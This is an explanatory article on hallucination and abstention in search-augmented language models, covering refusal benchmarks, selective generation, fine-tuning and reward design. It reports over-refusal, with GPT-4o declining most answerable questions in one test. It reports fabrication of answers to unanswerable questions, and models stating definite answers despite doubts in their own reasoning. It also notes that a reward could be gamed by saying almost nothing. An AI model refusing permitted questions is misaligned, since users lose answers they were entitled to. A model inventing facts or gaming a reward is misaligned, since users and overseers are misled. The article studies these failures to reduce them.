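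Many models now decide when to search again. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models without search and with up to ten searches per question. Half the questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no answer. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%, but declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

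Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. For the other eight, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while correct answers rose by almost 13 points, so search helped them overall. But when the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, correct answers levelled off after about seven searches, while refusals of unanswerable questions kept falling.

Models refused to answer more often when the search results directly showed that a question had no answer. Search results seldom show this for questions about private people, because people rarely publish articles saying that a private person has never been charged with fraud.

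Another team, led by a different Xie, tested newer models on harder questions. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, built 889 multi-hop questions that nobody could answer, because a fact was unknown, an assumption was false or a necessary detail was missing. Models could search Wikipedia up to eight times and had no instruction to refuse. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. These are the results for five of the ten models:

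| Model | Refused correctly: no search | With search | Answered anyway: no search | With search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

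Search made nine of the ten models worse at refusing correctly. But eight of the ten also answered fewer of the unanswerable questions with search than without it, often because they used all their searches and never replied. The benchmark counts these missing replies as failures, and they do waste money. An operator could turn them into refusals by having the software report that it found no answer when the searches run out. The benchmark can't measure how often the software would wrongly report this for answerable questions, because it doesn't include any.

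### Asking which person is meant

All ten models did worst on questions that left out a necessary detail, correctly refusing or asking for clarification only 1.2–11.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 answered 89.5% of these questions as if nothing were missing. There were only 86 such questions, but the other Xie team found the same weakness with ambiguous questions like "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. A search nearly always returns something about one of the possible meanings, which gives the model material for an answer.

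It is therefore safer for the software to decide when to ask which person the user means. If the retrieved passages carry identifiers for two women called Ana Ruiz, and the question doesn't make clear which one is meant, the software can show both ("finance director at Harbor Bank" and "chemist at Corvin Laboratories") and wait for a choice. This fails if the store covers only the chemist and the user meant the banker. If every answer stated which person it describes, the user could at least notice the mistake.

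### Refusing when the risk is too high

The simplest rule is to refuse whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, but this loses the many right answers that models give from partial text. Joren and colleagues instead combined sufficiency with the model's own confidence, in a method known as selective generation:

1. A rating model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or not. To save computation, they used a smaller rater than Gemini, which read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and passed it if any single piece was sufficient.
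2. The answering model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Closed models gave their two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers and had the model judge several times whether they were correct.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, turns the two signals into a risk of error:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\sigma(a+b\times\text{confidence}+c\times\text{sufficient})$$

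4. The system refuses if the risk is above a threshold that the operator chooses.

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The first step can fail on multi-hop questions because if Passage A is in one piece and Passage B is in another, neither piece is sufficient alone.

The method raised accuracy among answered questions by 2–10% over using confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The method did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence already predicted most of the errors, and the sufficiency label had a weight of zero in the regression.

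Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. The table uses made-up numbers for 100 questions, sorted from lowest risk to highest:

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 90% | 32 | 24 |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 83% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 61 | 19 | 76% | 42 | 4 |
| 100% | 65 | 35 | 65% | 30 | −40 |

The best choice is to answer 80 questions at λ = 1 and 40 at λ = 3. Going from 40 to 60 adds 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Those 20 answers are 70% accurate, which is above the 50% needed at λ = 1 but below the 75% needed at λ = 3.

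The predictor's accuracy depends on the questions used to fit it. One fitted on Wikipedia questions, which models can often answer from memory, would probably underestimate the risk of invented content in answers about private people.

### Telling the model to refuse

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes little effort and can reduce invented content. In Mohammadi's pilot, an instruction to answer only from the text and point out gaps nearly eliminated unsupported claims about topics the text didn't cover. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction on a much wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets. The instruction increased refusals in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many unnecessary ones.

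They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. Two models with extra training in reasoning refused 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. These two models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts. The models in this test date from early 2025 or before.

More detailed instructions can also increase wrong answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues added such instructions, including when to say "i don't know", to a retrieval system that used Llama 3 8B. On film questions, right answers fell from 52% to 35% and wrong ones rose from 48% to 55%. On finance questions, right answers fell from 34% to 19% and wrong ones from 66% to 55%. Each test had only 100 questions and the model is old, but the film result shows that these instructions can reduce right answers without reducing wrong ones.

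In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse too often as well as too rarely. For the single-passage version, they took 100 questions that all their leading models had answered correctly and altered the question or the passage to add uncertainty. Mild changes left the question answerable, while stronger ones made it unanswerable. They prompted each model either to answer or to give a code for its reason for refusing.

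GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). Longer reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested this way. When the evidence came from several documents, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, refused for the right reason only 47.4% of the time.

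The two studies seem to disagree about over-refusal, although both tested GPT-4o. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately made their answerable questions doubtful, so GPT-4o's over-refusal rate on ordinary questions is probably well below 60%. The prompts may also matter, because a list of refusal codes implies that many questions should be refused. An operator who adds a refusal instruction should therefore check how many answerable questions the system has stopped answering.

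### Quoting and citing

An operator can also have the model copy out the relevant sentences before it answers. Software can then search the retrieved text for each quotation and reject the answer if any are missing, so catching invented quotations doesn't require a language model. Asking for a citation after each claim also makes checking easier, because a checker has to compare the claim with only one or two passages.

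Both methods test only faithfulness to the text, so a model that confuses the two women can still quote the chemist's passage word for word. Readers also can't tell from quotations of Passages A and B who "she" is unless the software displays the passages' shared source. Citations that nobody checks offer even less protection. The legal research tools that the Stanford team audited provided citations and still hallucinated.

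### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Training can teach a model to refuse without an instruction in the prompt. However, Joren and colleagues found that training a small model to answer "I don't know" to some questions made it worse. They fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, replacing the correct answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient text.

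After fine-tuning, refusals on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. On HotpotQA, refusals fell from 9.2% to 2.0% and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The paper's introduction says that fine-tuning can lead to more refusals and fewer right answers, but this is true only compared with a model fine-tuned without any "I don't know" examples, which never refused. The 1,600 training examples with short, definite answers probably affected the model more than the 400 that taught it to refuse.

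For their competition, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to reply "i don't know" to nearly everything except comparisons, yes-or-no questions and questions with false premises. The model won the false-premise category but declined to answer most of the questions that retrieval is meant to answer. Letting a second model answer film questions from retrieved text raised the share of right answers by 2.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 1.3.

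### Rewarding refusals

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to decide in advance which questions the model should refuse. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if the model refuses}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

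This is the scoring rule right − λ × wrong, with λ = 1. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the model gives one refusal and one wrong answer to a question, their rewards are 0 and −1. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to refuse that question. If it gives one refusal and one right answer, the refusal's advantage is −1, and the model becomes more likely to answer. A reward for accuracy alone gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers, so the model would learn nothing from the first pair.

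Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for refusing. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval on CRAG, the question set from the competition Chen's team entered. The last column and some of the shares are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
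| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 1/3 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 1 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 3 |

The last column follows from the formula for the advantage, which doesn't change if one adds the same number to every reward or multiplies them all by the same positive number. If a is the reward for refusing, subtracting a from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − a gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal, and −λ for a wrong answer, where

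$$\lambda=\frac{1+a}{1-a}.$$

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best and that +0.5 makes the model refuse too much. But they evaluate the models at λ = 1, the setting that a reward of 0 trains for. At λ = 3, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6. The best reward therefore depends on how harmful errors are in the intended use.

The model learned to decline to answer mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong. On MuSiQue, which it hadn't trained on, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9% and right ones rose from 12.5% to 15.0%. The models in these tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their starting accuracy was low, so there were many wrong answers to remove.

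### Rewards from retrieved documents

Biographies have no single right answer, so *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) based the training reward on a comparison of each response with web pages on its subject. A response received 1 if a verifying model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. The trained model had no documents when it answered, so this method improves what a model writes from parametric memory.

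Training reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8% and right answers from about 20% to 18%, while the trained model refused to answer 55.2%. The "44.4%" reduction in incorrect answers given in the abstract is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 62%.

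This reward could teach a model to say very little, because an empty answer contradicts nothing. The researchers prevented that by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original version. When the penalty was too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

Invented facts about obscure people are harder to detect. If no retrieved page mentions Ana Ruiz's earlier employer, nothing contradicts the invented answer "Calder Trust", and it receives a full score. The researchers left out training questions for which they had fewer than three web pages, so the model was trained mostly on well-documented subjects.

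### Checking a draft

After the model has written a draft, software can make a final check for invented content. It splits the draft into claims, checks each one against the retrieved text, and deletes or rewrites any that the text doesn't support. Rewritten claims need checking too, because the model can introduce a new error while correcting an old one.

Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on the detector and on λ. With the imaginary detector from the previous section, if 5% of claims are false, deleting every flagged claim helps only if keeping a false claim does more harm than losing 95/40, or about 2.4, true ones. If 20% of claims are false, that threshold falls to 0.5.

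Counting claims this way ignores how they depend on each other. If a biography says that someone was charged with fraud and later acquitted, deleting the acquittal leaves a true statement that misleads the reader. A program that deletes claims should therefore remove or keep such statements together.

A system can also withhold the whole draft. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses a small model to estimate whether each passage supports the draft, contradicts it or does neither. A logistic regression combines these estimates into a verdict on the whole answer, with a deduction for missing or conflicting evidence. The system shows the draft only if the verdict is "supported" and the score is above a threshold.

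In a test built by removing passages or altering answers, this method reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the three possible verdicts, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. A simpler model that read all the passages together scored 0.89. When the system answered only 30% of questions, the share of its answers that lacked support fell from 25.9% to 16.4%.

The result reversed on HaluBench, a test of hallucination detection, where GPT-4o scored 0.74 and SURE-RAG 0.33. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that spotting a missing passage and spotting a natural hallucination are different tasks. Before relying on a checker, an operator would need to test it on errors from their own system.

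### Choosing λ for two uses

Suppose an employer uses a RAG system for a background check on a private person. A right answer saves half an hour of looking through records. A false report of a conviction takes the applicant 50 hours to correct, even if they don't lose the job. That makes λ = 50/0.5 = 100, so the system should answer only when it is more than 100/101, or about 99%, sure. In the made-up coverage table, even the 40 safest answers are only 90% accurate.

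To reduce invented content, a system that checks applicants' histories would do better to retrieve records and leave the conclusions to a person. It would search by identifier, show the original passages with their sources and dates, and write no summary of its own. If it finds nothing, it should say that the sources it searched contain no record, because a missing document doesn't prove a clean history. Someone should also confirm that each record belongs to the applicant before anyone acts on it.

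Now suppose a student wants a draft reading list. A good suggestion saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes two, so λ = 0.2 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The system should answer all 100 questions in the same table, since even its answers to the riskiest 20 are right 20% of the time.

This favours broad retrieval, with vector and keyword search, several rounds of searching and a large k. The model can also add titles from memory, as long as software looks each one up in a library catalogue and removes any that don't exist. The Newcastle results support this, since the system without retrieval scored highest when the penalty for wrong answers was small, although the questions were about Wikipedia. If the user is instead a lawyer who pastes the list into a court filing unread, an invented title does far more harm than wasting two minutes, and the same system needs a much higher threshold.
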